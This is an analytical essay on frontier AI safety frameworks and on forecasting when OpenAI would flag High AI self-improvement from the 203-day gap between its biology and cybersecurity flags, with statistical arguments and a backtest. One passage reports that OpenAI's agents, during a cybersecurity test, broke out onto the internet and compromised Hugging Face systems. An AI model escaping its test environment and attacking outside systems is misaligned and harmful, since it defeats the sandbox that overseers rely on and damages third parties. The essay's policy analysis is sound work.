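# Inferring when AI autonomy and AI research thresholds follow from the gap between biological and cyber flags

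## Capability thresholds, flags and the lag between them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for handling models that could do serious harm. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. The main thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that does AI research. A flag is a developer's public statement that a model has reached a threshold, or that the developer is treating the model as if it had.

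OpenAI raised its first flag for biology in July 2025, its first for cyberattack in February 2026 and its first for AI research in November 2026. The lag is the calendar time between the same developer's first flags in two domains. If cyberattack came some months after biology, autonomous operation and AI research automation might follow after a similar lag. Autonomous operation means that an AI system pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. AI research automation means that AI does some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. How well one lag predicts another depends on what the thresholds require and what a flag records.

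### The thresholds at three developers

OpenAI sets two levels in each domain. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), High means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Severe harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The definitions for the three domains, in shortened form, are these:

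| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to laboratory equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws | The model, given tools, builds working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a high-level goal alone |
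| AI self-improvement | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024 | The model fully automates AI research: it is a superhuman research scientist, or it yields a new model generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months running |

AI self-improvement is OpenAI's name for the domain that covers AI doing AI research and development.

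A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it deploys a model and security controls while it develops it, though the requirements vary by domain. In biology, OpenAI must protect against misuse before outside release. In cybersecurity, it must also protect against the model itself acting against instructions once the model is used widely inside the company. In AI self-improvement, a High rating requires only the security controls. A flag in that domain is therefore less of an obstacle to a product launch than a flag in either of the others, which gives OpenAI different incentives to raise or withhold it.

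The rule is stricter at the Critical level, where OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level, which it did in cybersecurity, and a partial slowdown followed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, restarted a large paused training run on 28 August, and then judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.

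The table follows the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was still in force when OpenAI rated its models in 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation for a new document on legal compliance. The criteria for Critical cybersecurity in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report issued with the model, match the 2025 wording. In August, OpenAI committed to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still drafting rules for the training stage. Flags raised under a new text may not be comparable with those of 2025 and 2026.

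Anthropic sets a different threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it could replace the company's research staff at competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. The third version of its policy, released in February 2026, used the wording "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic issued version 3.1 with a clearer definition, it explained that readers could take this phrase to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or researchers' productivity. The two can differ widely. If progress also depends on computing power, researchers who work twice as fast will not produce twice the progress. On either reading, the threshold is well below OpenAI's Critical level, which involves a fivefold speed-up, and probably above OpenAI's High level, where each researcher gains one good assistant.

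Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, but its levels for biological weapons and cyberattack concern substantial help to attackers, which is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one. For AI research, the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team engaged in improving AI, at comparable cost. Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests with an alert line set below each level, to allow time to prepare safeguards. An alert means that a model may be close to the level, so it is not equivalent to an OpenAI flag, which is a declaration. This is one reason to measure lags within a single company.

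### Crossing, finding and flag

Each flag follows two events, the crossing and the finding. The crossing is when a model first has the ability that a threshold describes, whether or not anyone has noticed. The finding is when the developer concludes that the model has it. The flag is the developer's public announcement of that conclusion, typically on the day of release.

Astra shows how far apart these dates can be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before from tests over the preceding few days. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold, and on 3 September it released the model, with the rating in the system card. Someone who dates the flag from the release puts it 27 days later than someone who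 dates it from the August announcement. The crossing itself has no known date, but it came before the August tests, which could only reveal an ability the model already had.

Some outside experts thought that another model had crossed the threshold even earlier. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken out onto the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI was rating its newest released model, GPT-5.6, as High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), published on 25 July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if such an episode fell short of Critical, OpenAI should give the public a much fuller account of how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported a narrower reading, under which Critical might require a more severe kind of flaw,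 such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The published definition does not settle whether the episode qualifies. A model can meet it by being able to attack flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, which one break-in does not show. It can also meet it by devising and executing a new attack strategy from a high-level goal alone, and the break-in could satisfy this condition only if the strategy counts as new and the target as hardened. If Wildeford's suspicion was right, the crossing preceded the finding by more than five weeks.

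A finding can take a long time and be open to dispute because the thresholds describe what could happen in the world, and no test measures that directly. As one substitute for testing Critical ability in biology, OpenAI had Astra predict how single mutations alter a protein's function and scored the predictions against unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI set the mark at an R² of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. On a second task, predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals, the mark was 0.75 and Astra's best score was 0.45. OpenAI admitted that setting such marks is difficult, and an R² of 0.60 is clearly a long way from an expert building a new pathogen.

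The evidence on cybersecurity was more direct, though it also required judgement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that some of them had appeared in its training data. It therefore built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI's specialists then had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or direction. OpenAI reported that Astra found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI inferred from these results that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems.

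Only OpenAI can take the step, too. A group of its senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside bodies test its models in some domains. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that outside testers examined GPT-5.5, an earlier model, for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI self-improvement. So the date of a flag has depended most on OpenAI's own word in AI self-improvement, the domain where the next flag matters most for this question.

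It also matters which model is flagged. OpenAI flagged AI self-improvement in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it is deploying externally at the High level, so an internal model could have reached High earlier. A developer that uses its best models for its own research before selling them will tend to flag a threshold some time after crossing it, especially in this domain.

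### Flags raised out of caution

A flag can also come before a crossing. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf, and treated it as High in biology. The threshold for High is that a model could give a novice real help towards causing grave biological damage. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". A developer raises a precautionary flag like this one when it lacks definitive evidence of a crossing but cannot rule one out. The safeguards apply just as they would after a firm finding.

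OpenAI used nearly the same sentences about GPT-5. A year later, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was "treating" three new models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, while stating that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. "Treating" a model as High leaves open whether it has the ability. By November 2026 OpenAI was making the firmer claim for biology too, saying in the passage Mowshowitz quotes that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold. OpenAI moved from precaution to a finding at some point in those sixteen months, but the date of the first biology flag does not show when.

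The true crossing may also have come before July 2025. OpenAI warned in the ChatGPT agent card that its tests give a lower bound on ability, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more than the testers saw. Incomplete testing can therefore delay a flag until after the crossing, while caution can lead a developer to raise it early. It is unclear which effect was stronger, so the crossing could have come before or after the flag.

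### What a lag measures

A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let *c* be the date of a crossing and *d* the delay from crossing to flag, which is negative when a precautionary flag comes early. The flag date is then *c* + *d*. For biology (B) and cybersecurity (C), the lag is

lag = (*c*<sub>C</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) + (*d*<sub>C</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>).

The first bracket is the gap between the abilities themselves, which is what a forecaster wants to know. The second is the difference between the developer's delays in declaring them. The lag equals the gap only if the two delays are equal. Suppose the lag is seven months, the biology flag came two months before its crossing, and the cybersecurity flag came one month after its crossing. The abilities then arrived only four months apart. Release schedules add some noise, since a flag held until a launch takes the launch's date.

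High measures something different in each domain, so even a perfectly measured gap would not be a distance on a single scale of difficulty. In biology it depends on how much the model helps a novice, in cybersecurity largely on what the model can automate, and in AI self-improvement on how the model affects the output of one company's staff. OpenAI could have set any of these thresholds somewhat higher or lower, which would have changed the lag without any change in the models. The order of domains can also change. Biology was the first to reach High, but cybersecurity was the first to reach Critical, with Astra still below OpenAI's marks on the new Critical tests in biology. OpenAI has had no High or Critical level for autonomous operation since April 2025, when it split up its former "model autonomy" domain, so there may never be a flag to measure from.

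The flags don't provide a steady measure of ability between them. The usual candidate for one is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The doubling time is how long the best available time horizon takes to double, and it can be used to estimate roughly when models will reach thresholds that none has reached yet. What can we infer about the next lag from one known lag, perhaps together with the doubling time?

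## When each flag was raised and how long the gaps were

OpenAI flagged biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement under one version of its framework, so a forecaster can compare the two gaps between them. At the High level, OpenAI flagged cybersecurity 203 days after biology, and AI self-improvement 285 days after cybersecurity. Anthropic's gap between biology and cyberattack was longer than OpenAI's, and Google DeepMind reported a cyberattack warning before a biology one.

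| Developer | Date | Model | What the developer announced | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| OpenAI | 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out | Precaution |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Finding, announced on 1 September |
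| OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Finding |
| Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stricter safeguards against biological misuse | Precaution |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected organisations only, because of hacking ability | Release decision |
| Google DeepMind | June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert for cyberattack | Early-warning test |
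| Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert for biological and related weapons | Early-warning test |

Critical cybersecurity has two rows because OpenAI took most of a month to reach a firm view. On 18 August, it was still writing that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The 7 August date is fairer to compare with February because on both occasions OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the threshold and immediately tightened its safeguards. Cybersecurity went from High to Critical in 183 days if we count to 7 August, or 210 days if we count to the release. OpenAI released a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity 75 days before it released one at the High level in AI self-improvement.

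### What each date rests on

Precautionary flags mark both ends of the 203-day lag, and the evidence behind them differs a good deal.

The biology results for GPT-5.3-Codex, seven months after July 2025, were still mixed. OpenAI used 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. Each question introduced a serious error into a protocol, described the bad result and asked for a fix. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience had a median score of 42% on the same questions, and every model in OpenAI's comparison scored lower. On 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, all the models beat the specialists' median of 22.1%. These results don't show when a model crossed the High threshold, which concerns help to novices. A model can help a novice without matching an expert, so a model that scores below 42% could still meet the threshold.

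The cybersecurity flag has a more definite trigger. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It matched each skill with a test and set a "canary" (warning) threshold on each.

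OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges to test how well a model finds flaws. In these challenges, the model breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI scored the chance that at least one of twelve attempts would succeed, which measures a model's peak ability. OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. The model had to probe each application from outside, without source code or a description of the flaw, and OpenAI scored single attempts, so an unreliable model scored lower. OpenAI tested whole attacks with its own Cyber Range, an emulated network in which the model carries out a multi-step operation.

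GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three warning lines. OpenAI regarded this as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the Cyber Range has no defenders and its networks are tidier than real ones. The model also failed to solve some scenarios. OpenAI therefore raised the flag only as a precaution.

GPT-5.3-Codex's margin over GPT-5.2-Codex looks thin. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had judged in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency needed for High. The two models tied on the capture-the-flag challenges, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, the consistency test. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. The Cyber Range may have separated the models more clearly, though OpenAI had enlarged it between the two verdicts, so each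 verdict rested on a different set of scenarios. OpenAI's senior staff also weighed other evidence. If OpenAI had set its bar for consistency slightly lower, GPT-5.2-Codex might have received the flag, and the cyber flag would have followed the biological one by 154 days instead of 203.

The flag for AI self-improvement differs in that OpenAI did not describe it as precautionary. The company determined that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets" the High threshold. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging", which suggests he thought it could have withheld the rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) noted that GPT-6.2 Sol, released on the same day, fell below High in this domain but shared Astra's ratings in the other two.

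The two OpenAI lags therefore measure slightly different things, because the first (203 days) runs between two precautionary flags and the second (285 days) runs from a precautionary flag to a finding. A developer that flags as soon as it cannot rule a threshold out will often flag earlier than one that waits until it is sure, and never later. If OpenAI had already been unable to rule out High for a model before GPT-6.2 Astra, a second lag measured between precautionary flags would be shorter than 285 days.

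### The range behind each lag

Each domain's flag has an exact date, but we can only estimate a window for when the threshold was crossed. If OpenAI rated one model below a threshold and flagged a later one, it is natural to assume the crossing happened between the two releases.

| Threshold | Last model below it | First model flagged | Width of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | o3, 16 April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 92 days |
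| Cybersecurity, High | GPT-5.2-Codex, 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 49 days |
| AI self-improvement, High | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 75 days |

OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at High in AI self-improvement that it was deploying externally, so every model it had released before then, including GPT-6 Astra, must have been below High. GPT-6 Astra therefore belongs in the table.

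The biology and cybersecurity crossings were between 154 and 295 days apart. The shortest gap assumes that biology crossed on the last day of its window, 17 July 2025, and cybersecurity on the first day of its own, 18 December 2025. The longest assumes that biology crossed on 16 April 2025 and cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. The same calculation gives a gap of 210 to 334 days between cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

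| Gap | Between flags | Between crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Biology to cybersecurity | 203 days | 154 to 295 days |
| Cybersecurity to AI self-improvement | 285 days | 210 to 334 days |

The ranges for the two gaps overlap from 210 to 295 days, so the gaps could have been equal. For example, crossings on 10 June 2025, 5 February 2026 and 3 October 2026 would each be 240 days after the last and fit every rating in the table.

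Comparing the two ranges side by side hides a connection between them, because both gaps depend on the cybersecurity crossing. Moving that crossing a week earlier shortens the gap from biology by a week and lengthens the gap to AI self-improvement by a week, which changes the difference between them by two. Let *B*, *C* and *S* be the crossing dates for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The later gap exceeds the earlier one by

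(*S* − *C*) − (*C* − *B*) = *S* + *B* − 2*C*.

The later gap between flags is 82 days longer than the earlier one. Between crossings, the later gap could be anywhere from 85 days shorter to 180 days longer. If every date in each window is equally likely and the three dates are independent, the probability that the later gap is longer is about 85%. That is some evidence of a real difference, but only if the windows are right.

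### How far to trust the windows

The first doubt is which model counts as the last one below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI published cards for two models between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and is dated 26 October, and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) followed on 30 October. If both models went to outside users, both must have been below High. Using GPT-Rosalind-6 as the last model below High would shrink the window to 18 days and raise the shortest possible gap between cybersecurity and AI self-improvement from 210 to 267 days.

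The start of the biology window might move too. OpenAI later wrote that in June 2025 its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. Taken at face value, this means they had not crossed it by the start of that month, which cuts the longest possible gap between biology and cybersecurity from 295 to 249 days. With both changes, the ranges no longer overlap, so the gap to AI self-improvement must be the longer one.

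Rosalind and Terra are poor guides to the limits of OpenAI's ability, though, because Rosalind is a life-sciences model and Terra does not belong to the Astra line. A weaker or more specialised model can fall below a threshold that the company's strongest model has already passed, as GPT-6.2 Sol did on the day OpenAI flagged GPT-6.2 Astra. If Sol counted as the last model below the threshold, the window would have zero width and the crossing would have happened on launch day. GPT-6 Astra is the better choice because it was the previous release in the same line. The June 2025 statement is stronger evidence, but it too records OpenAI's judgement of its models rather than a measured date.

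Unreleased models are a larger problem, because they can put a crossing before the window opens. GPT-6.1 Astra, an unreleased successor that existed by September 2026, may have met the threshold first. Work on later versions was under way even before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The released models therefore imply a gap of at least 210 days, but the true gap could be shorter. The same problem applies to biology and cybersecurity, since OpenAI also had unreleased models in 2025, but it matters most for AI self-improvement.

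The later gap of 285 days may also include time when OpenAI chose to slow down. In mid-2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. If GPT-6.2 Astra depended on any of that work, the pauses lengthened the gap, but the available dates do not show by how much. Subtracting the two weeks would leave 271 days, still well above 203. The actual delay could have been shorter than two weeks if some of the delayed work ran in parallel with other training, or longer because of the holds on larger runs.

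The most serious weakness is at the other end of the windows, where the calculation assumes that a flagged model has crossed the threshold. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI claimed only that it could not rule this out. A stricter reader would wait for firm findings. In cybersecurity, the finding that Astra met Critical on 1 September 2026 also establishes that it met High, because a model that can attack many hardened systems unaided must already have removed the bottlenecks that define the lower level. In biology, the firm statement about both GPT-6.2 models dates from 17 November 2026.

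Using those dates as the ends of the windows puts the biology crossing between April 2025 and November 2026, and the cybersecurity crossing between December 2025 and September 2026. Cybersecurity could then have crossed up to 503 days after biology or up to 334 days before it. These extremes are implausible, since OpenAI had some reason to suspect each ability when it raised each flag. But the tighter range of 154 to 295 days and the claim that biology crossed first both assume that those suspicions were correct.

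### A longer lag at Anthropic and a reversed one at Google DeepMind

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter biological safeguards 56 days before OpenAI raised its biology flag. Like OpenAI, it acted without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months after OpenAI's first cybersecurity flag. Its lag from biology to cyberattack was ten to eleven months, more than one and a half times OpenAI's 203 days.

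The Mythos date is only a stand-in for a flag, because it marks a decision about who may use the model rather than a declaration that the model has reached a written threshold. A company might restrict a model well before or well after it would make such a declaration. Adding a third date for AI research would not make the two companies' records match either. Anthropic's AI research threshold is probably harder to reach than the other company's, so the two would likely flag AI research at different times even if their models were identical.

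At Google DeepMind, the cyberattack alert came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered it by June 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built to reason for longer about each problem, triggered the alert for biological and related weapons in August. The lag is measured from biology to cyberattack, as for the other two developers, so it is negative, between one and two months.

This does not prove that Google DeepMind's models acquired the two abilities in the reverse order. The company chooses how far below each threshold to set the alert line, and a lower line for cyberattack would produce an earlier alert from the same models. The two alerts also came from different versions of Gemini 2.5, so the dates depend partly on which version the company finished and tested first.

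OpenAI's first cybersecurity flag was closer to one of these alerts than its "High" label suggests. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a set of warning lines, and OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards for the full threshold. If OpenAI had treated those lines as Google DeepMind treats its own, the February 2026 evidence would probably have led to an alert rather than a flag, and the 203-day lag would not exist.

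## The argument from one lag to the next, premise by premise

OpenAI flagged cybersecurity 203 days after biology. The simplest forecast of the next flag adds another 203 days to the cybersecurity flag of 5 February 2026, which gives 27 August 2026 for AI self-improvement. This forecast needs four premises:

1. Flags track crossings. The delay between a crossing and its flag is about the same in every domain.
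2. One general capability drives all the domains. A model crosses each threshold when a single underlying level of ability gets high enough.
3. The thresholds are evenly spaced. AI research lies about as far beyond cybersecurity on that single scale as cybersecurity lies beyond biology.
4. Growth keeps its pace. General capability rises as fast after the cybersecurity flag as it did before.

If all four premises are true, the second lag must equal the first. A small model shows that this conclusion depends mostly on the premise of even spacing.

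### The simplest model

Let *G* be general capability and suppose that it grows at a steady rate *v*. Let *g*<sub>d</sub> be the level of *G* at which OpenAI flags domain *d*. The lag between domains *i* and *j* is the distance between their levels divided by the speed of growth:

lag from *i* to *j* = (*g*<sub>j</sub> − *g*<sub>i</sub>) / *v*.

For biology (B), cybersecurity (C) and AI self-improvement (S), the two lags are

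first lag = (*g*<sub>C</sub> − *g*<sub>B</sub>) / *v*, second lag = (*g*<sub>S</sub> − *g*<sub>C</sub>) / *v*.

The first lag does not depend on *g*<sub>S</sub>. Suppose that *G* rises by one point a month and that OpenAI flags biology at 10 points and cybersecurity at 17, so the first lag is seven months. The second lag is then three months if the AI research threshold is at 20 points, seven months if it is at 24, and 23 months if it is at 40. A forecaster who knows only the first lag can't tell which of these cases holds.

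Dividing one lag by the other gives

second lag = first lag × (*g*<sub>S</sub> − *g*<sub>C</sub>) / (*g*<sub>C</sub> − *g*<sub>B</sub>).

The premise of even spacing sets the fraction to 1. Evidence about biology or cybersecurity cannot justify that value, so the premise needs evidence about AI research.

If growth also changes speed, from *v*<sub>1</sub> during the first lag to *v*<sub>2</sub> during the second, the right-hand side is multiplied by *v*<sub>1</sub>/*v*<sub>2</sub>. OpenAI's second lag was 285 days, or 1.40 times the first. That ratio could result from the same speed over a distance 40% longer, a 29% lower speed over an equal distance, or double the speed over a distance 2.8 times as long. The two flag dates for each lag are therefore not enough to determine distance and speed separately.

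### What it would take to defend each premise

The forecast can tolerate some delay in flagging. If the crossings are evenly spaced and *d* is the delay from crossing to flag, the AI self-improvement flag misses its predicted date by

*d*<sub>B</sub> + *d*<sub>S</sub> − 2*d*<sub>C</sub>.

This is zero when the delays are equal or grow by the same amount each time. It is not zero if OpenAI changes its standard of proof for only one domain, as it may have done when it flagged AI self-improvement based on a finding rather than as a precaution. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and found 25 days later that it did. If OpenAI needed as long for AI self-improvement, the gap between precautionary dates would be 260 days, and the forecast would be off by 57 days rather than 82.

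Uncertainty about the crossing dates matters more. Even if the other three premises hold exactly, the 92-day window for the biology crossing and the 49-day window for cybersecurity put the predicted crossing for AI self-improvement between 21 May and 27 November 2026. OpenAI also replaced its tests of AI self-improvement when it launched GPT-5.6, because models were close to the maximum score on one of the old tests and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. This changed the evidence that could trigger a flag, although the written threshold stayed the same.

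The premise of one general capability implies that models pass the thresholds in a single order, so a model that has passed a higher threshold must have passed all the lower ones. OpenAI's ratings fit this, since GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of GPT-6.2 Astra only in AI self-improvement, the domain OpenAI flagged last. The scores behind the ratings fit less well. GPT-5.3-Codex triggered the cybersecurity flag, yet OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. According to Mowshowitz, results on the High-level biology tests slipped slightly when GPT-6.2 arrived. Neither result refutes a common driver, since models that have nearly mastered a test have little room to improve, and refusals can lower a score. But a forecaster watching only biology in those months would have seen no sign of what was coming in the other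 domains.

A deeper problem with even spacing is that general capability has no natural unit. If three models have time horizons of one, two and four hours, the second step is twice as long as the first when measured in hours, but the two steps are equal when measured in doublings. Both scales rank the models correctly, so the ranking alone gives no reason to prefer either. "About as far beyond" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses and justifies a scale.

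Measuring ability by the date on which the best model reached each level would make growth steady by definition, at one day per day, but it would also make the argument circular. On that scale, saying that the thresholds are evenly spaced is the same as saying that the second lag will equal the first, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Comparing the wording of the thresholds doesn't help much either, because help for a novice, automated attacks and research output have no common measure. Better evidence would be a test of AI research skill, with a pass mark set in advance and scores from several successive models. OpenAI has part of this in a debugging test, which uses 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of 32 bugs, and that this was below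 its indicative level for High. It expects debugging to be an early sign of wider gains in research ability.

With scores like these from enough models, a forecaster could project when the best model would reach the mark without using the lag between biology and cybersecurity. A forecaster who knew the relative distances but not the speed of growth could still use the lag to work out the speed, but couldn't get the distances from it.

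### What one interval can support

A forecaster could drop the model of general capability and assume only that the gaps between flags are independent draws from the same distribution. The second gap is then as likely to be longer than the first as shorter, so the first gap, 203 days, is the median forecast for the second. This holds for any continuous distribution, but the range around the median depends on the distribution's shape.

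The standard choice for waiting times, when nothing is known beyond an average, is the exponential distribution. It describes an event that is equally likely to happen on any day, however long the wait has already been. If the daily rate is *λ* and the first gap is *x*, the chance that the second gap is longer than *r* times *x* is e<sup>−*λrx*</sup>. Averaging over all the values that the first gap could have taken gives 1/(1 + *r*), and *λ* drops out. Hence

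chance that the next gap is at most *r* times the first = *r* / (1 + *r*).

Setting this to 5% and then to 95% gives the ends of a 90% range, *r* = 1/19 and *r* = 19. Starting from 203 days, the range runs from about 11 days to 10.6 years.

A second gap narrows the forecast only a little. With two gaps that add up to 488 days, the chance that the next one is longer than *t* times the total is 1/(1 + *t*)². The 90% range now runs from about 13 days to 4.6 years, and the median is almost unchanged at 202 days. The average of the two gaps is higher, at 244 days, because an exponential distribution's long tail pulls its average above its median.

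The one-gap formula is better known from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for predicting how much longer something will last, using only its present age. He reasoned that if nothing is special about the moment when somebody observes it, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in its lifetime. The chance that the remaining life is at most *r* times the age is then *r*/(1 + *r*). Gott offered this as a method that would work for almost anything.

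*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* argues that the Bayesian version of Gott's argument, which Gott endorsed, yields his rule only with one particular prior, meaning a set of beliefs about lifetimes held before looking at the age. Under this prior, a lifetime of one to ten days is as likely as one of ten to a hundred days, or of a hundred to a thousand. The follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), makes this dependence explicit by starting with a distribution of total durations and only then assuming that all starting times are equally likely.

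The calculation for flags also has a Bayesian version, which needs the same kind of prior for the average gap. The range is so wide because this prior allows for average gaps of both a day and a century, which nobody who follows AI considers realistic. A forecaster may reasonably cut off the far end of the range because AI developers release new models every few months and each one tends to be better than the last. But the narrower range then comes mostly from knowledge about the pace of AI, and very little from the 203-day lag.

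### The backtest

The record allows one test of the rule. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High in AI self-improvement, so the threshold had not yet been reached when the second gap began. The rule's median forecast for the flag was 27 August, and the flag came 82 days later, on 17 November.

This is a poor result for a precise forecast, because it missed by 40% of the predicted lag. A security team that planned to have its controls ready by the end of August would have been almost three months early, which is safer than being late. If the thresholds had been closer together, the same method could have made the team late by as much.

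The flag landed at the 58th percentile of the exponential rule's forecast, inside the 90% range. That range ran from mid-February 2026 to August 2036, so almost any date OpenAI might have chosen would have counted as a success. The success is therefore very weak evidence for the rule.

The exponential rule also gives strange results when a flag is overdue. Suppose that by 27 August, 203 days after the cybersecurity flag, nothing has been announced for AI self-improvement. Under the rule, the long wait suggests that gaps are longer than the forecaster had thought. The median remaining wait becomes 406 days, which moves the forecast to October 2027, and the chance of a flag within the next 82 days is only 17%. Anyone who believes that capability is climbing steadily towards a fixed threshold would draw the opposite conclusion, that each quiet week brings the flag closer. The exponential rule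 leaves out this belief, which is most of what makes the original argument attractive.

### More regular gaps

Defenders of the lag can reasonably reply that AI progress does not resemble radioactive decay. If the gaps between thresholds are more regular than the exponential distribution implies, one gap is a much better guide to the next.

Suppose each gap consists of one or more equal steps, each with an exponentially distributed wait. Long and short waits partly cancel out, so the total varies less relative to its average as the number of steps grows. With one step, the standard deviation is as large as the average. It falls to 50% of the average with four steps and 20% with 25.

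| Standard deviation of gaps | 90% range for the next gap, given 203 days | Percentile of the actual 285 days | Chance that two gaps differ by a factor of 1.40 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the average (exponential) | 11 days to 10.6 years | 58th | 17% |
| 50% of the average | 59 to 698 days | 68th | 36% |
| 20% of the average | 127 to 325 days | 88th | 77% |

The bottom row would make a useful forecast. From February 2026, it would have given a range of June to December for the flag, and the actual date fell late in that range. OpenAI's two gaps, of 203 and 285 days, are also modest evidence for regularity, because gaps this similar are more common when the variation is small. They favour the bottom row over the top one by a factor of just under three, which would move someone from even odds to about 74% in favour of the bottom row.

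Smooth progress would partly justify assuming the table's bottom row in advance. If models improve through many small advances, and no single breakthrough accounts for much of the gain, then the time needed to complete 25 steps is fairly predictable. However, the table also assumes that the next threshold is 25 steps away because the last one was, and smooth progress doesn't support that assumption. If AI research were 50 steps beyond cybersecurity, smooth progress would still let us predict the date precisely, but the gap would be about twice as long.

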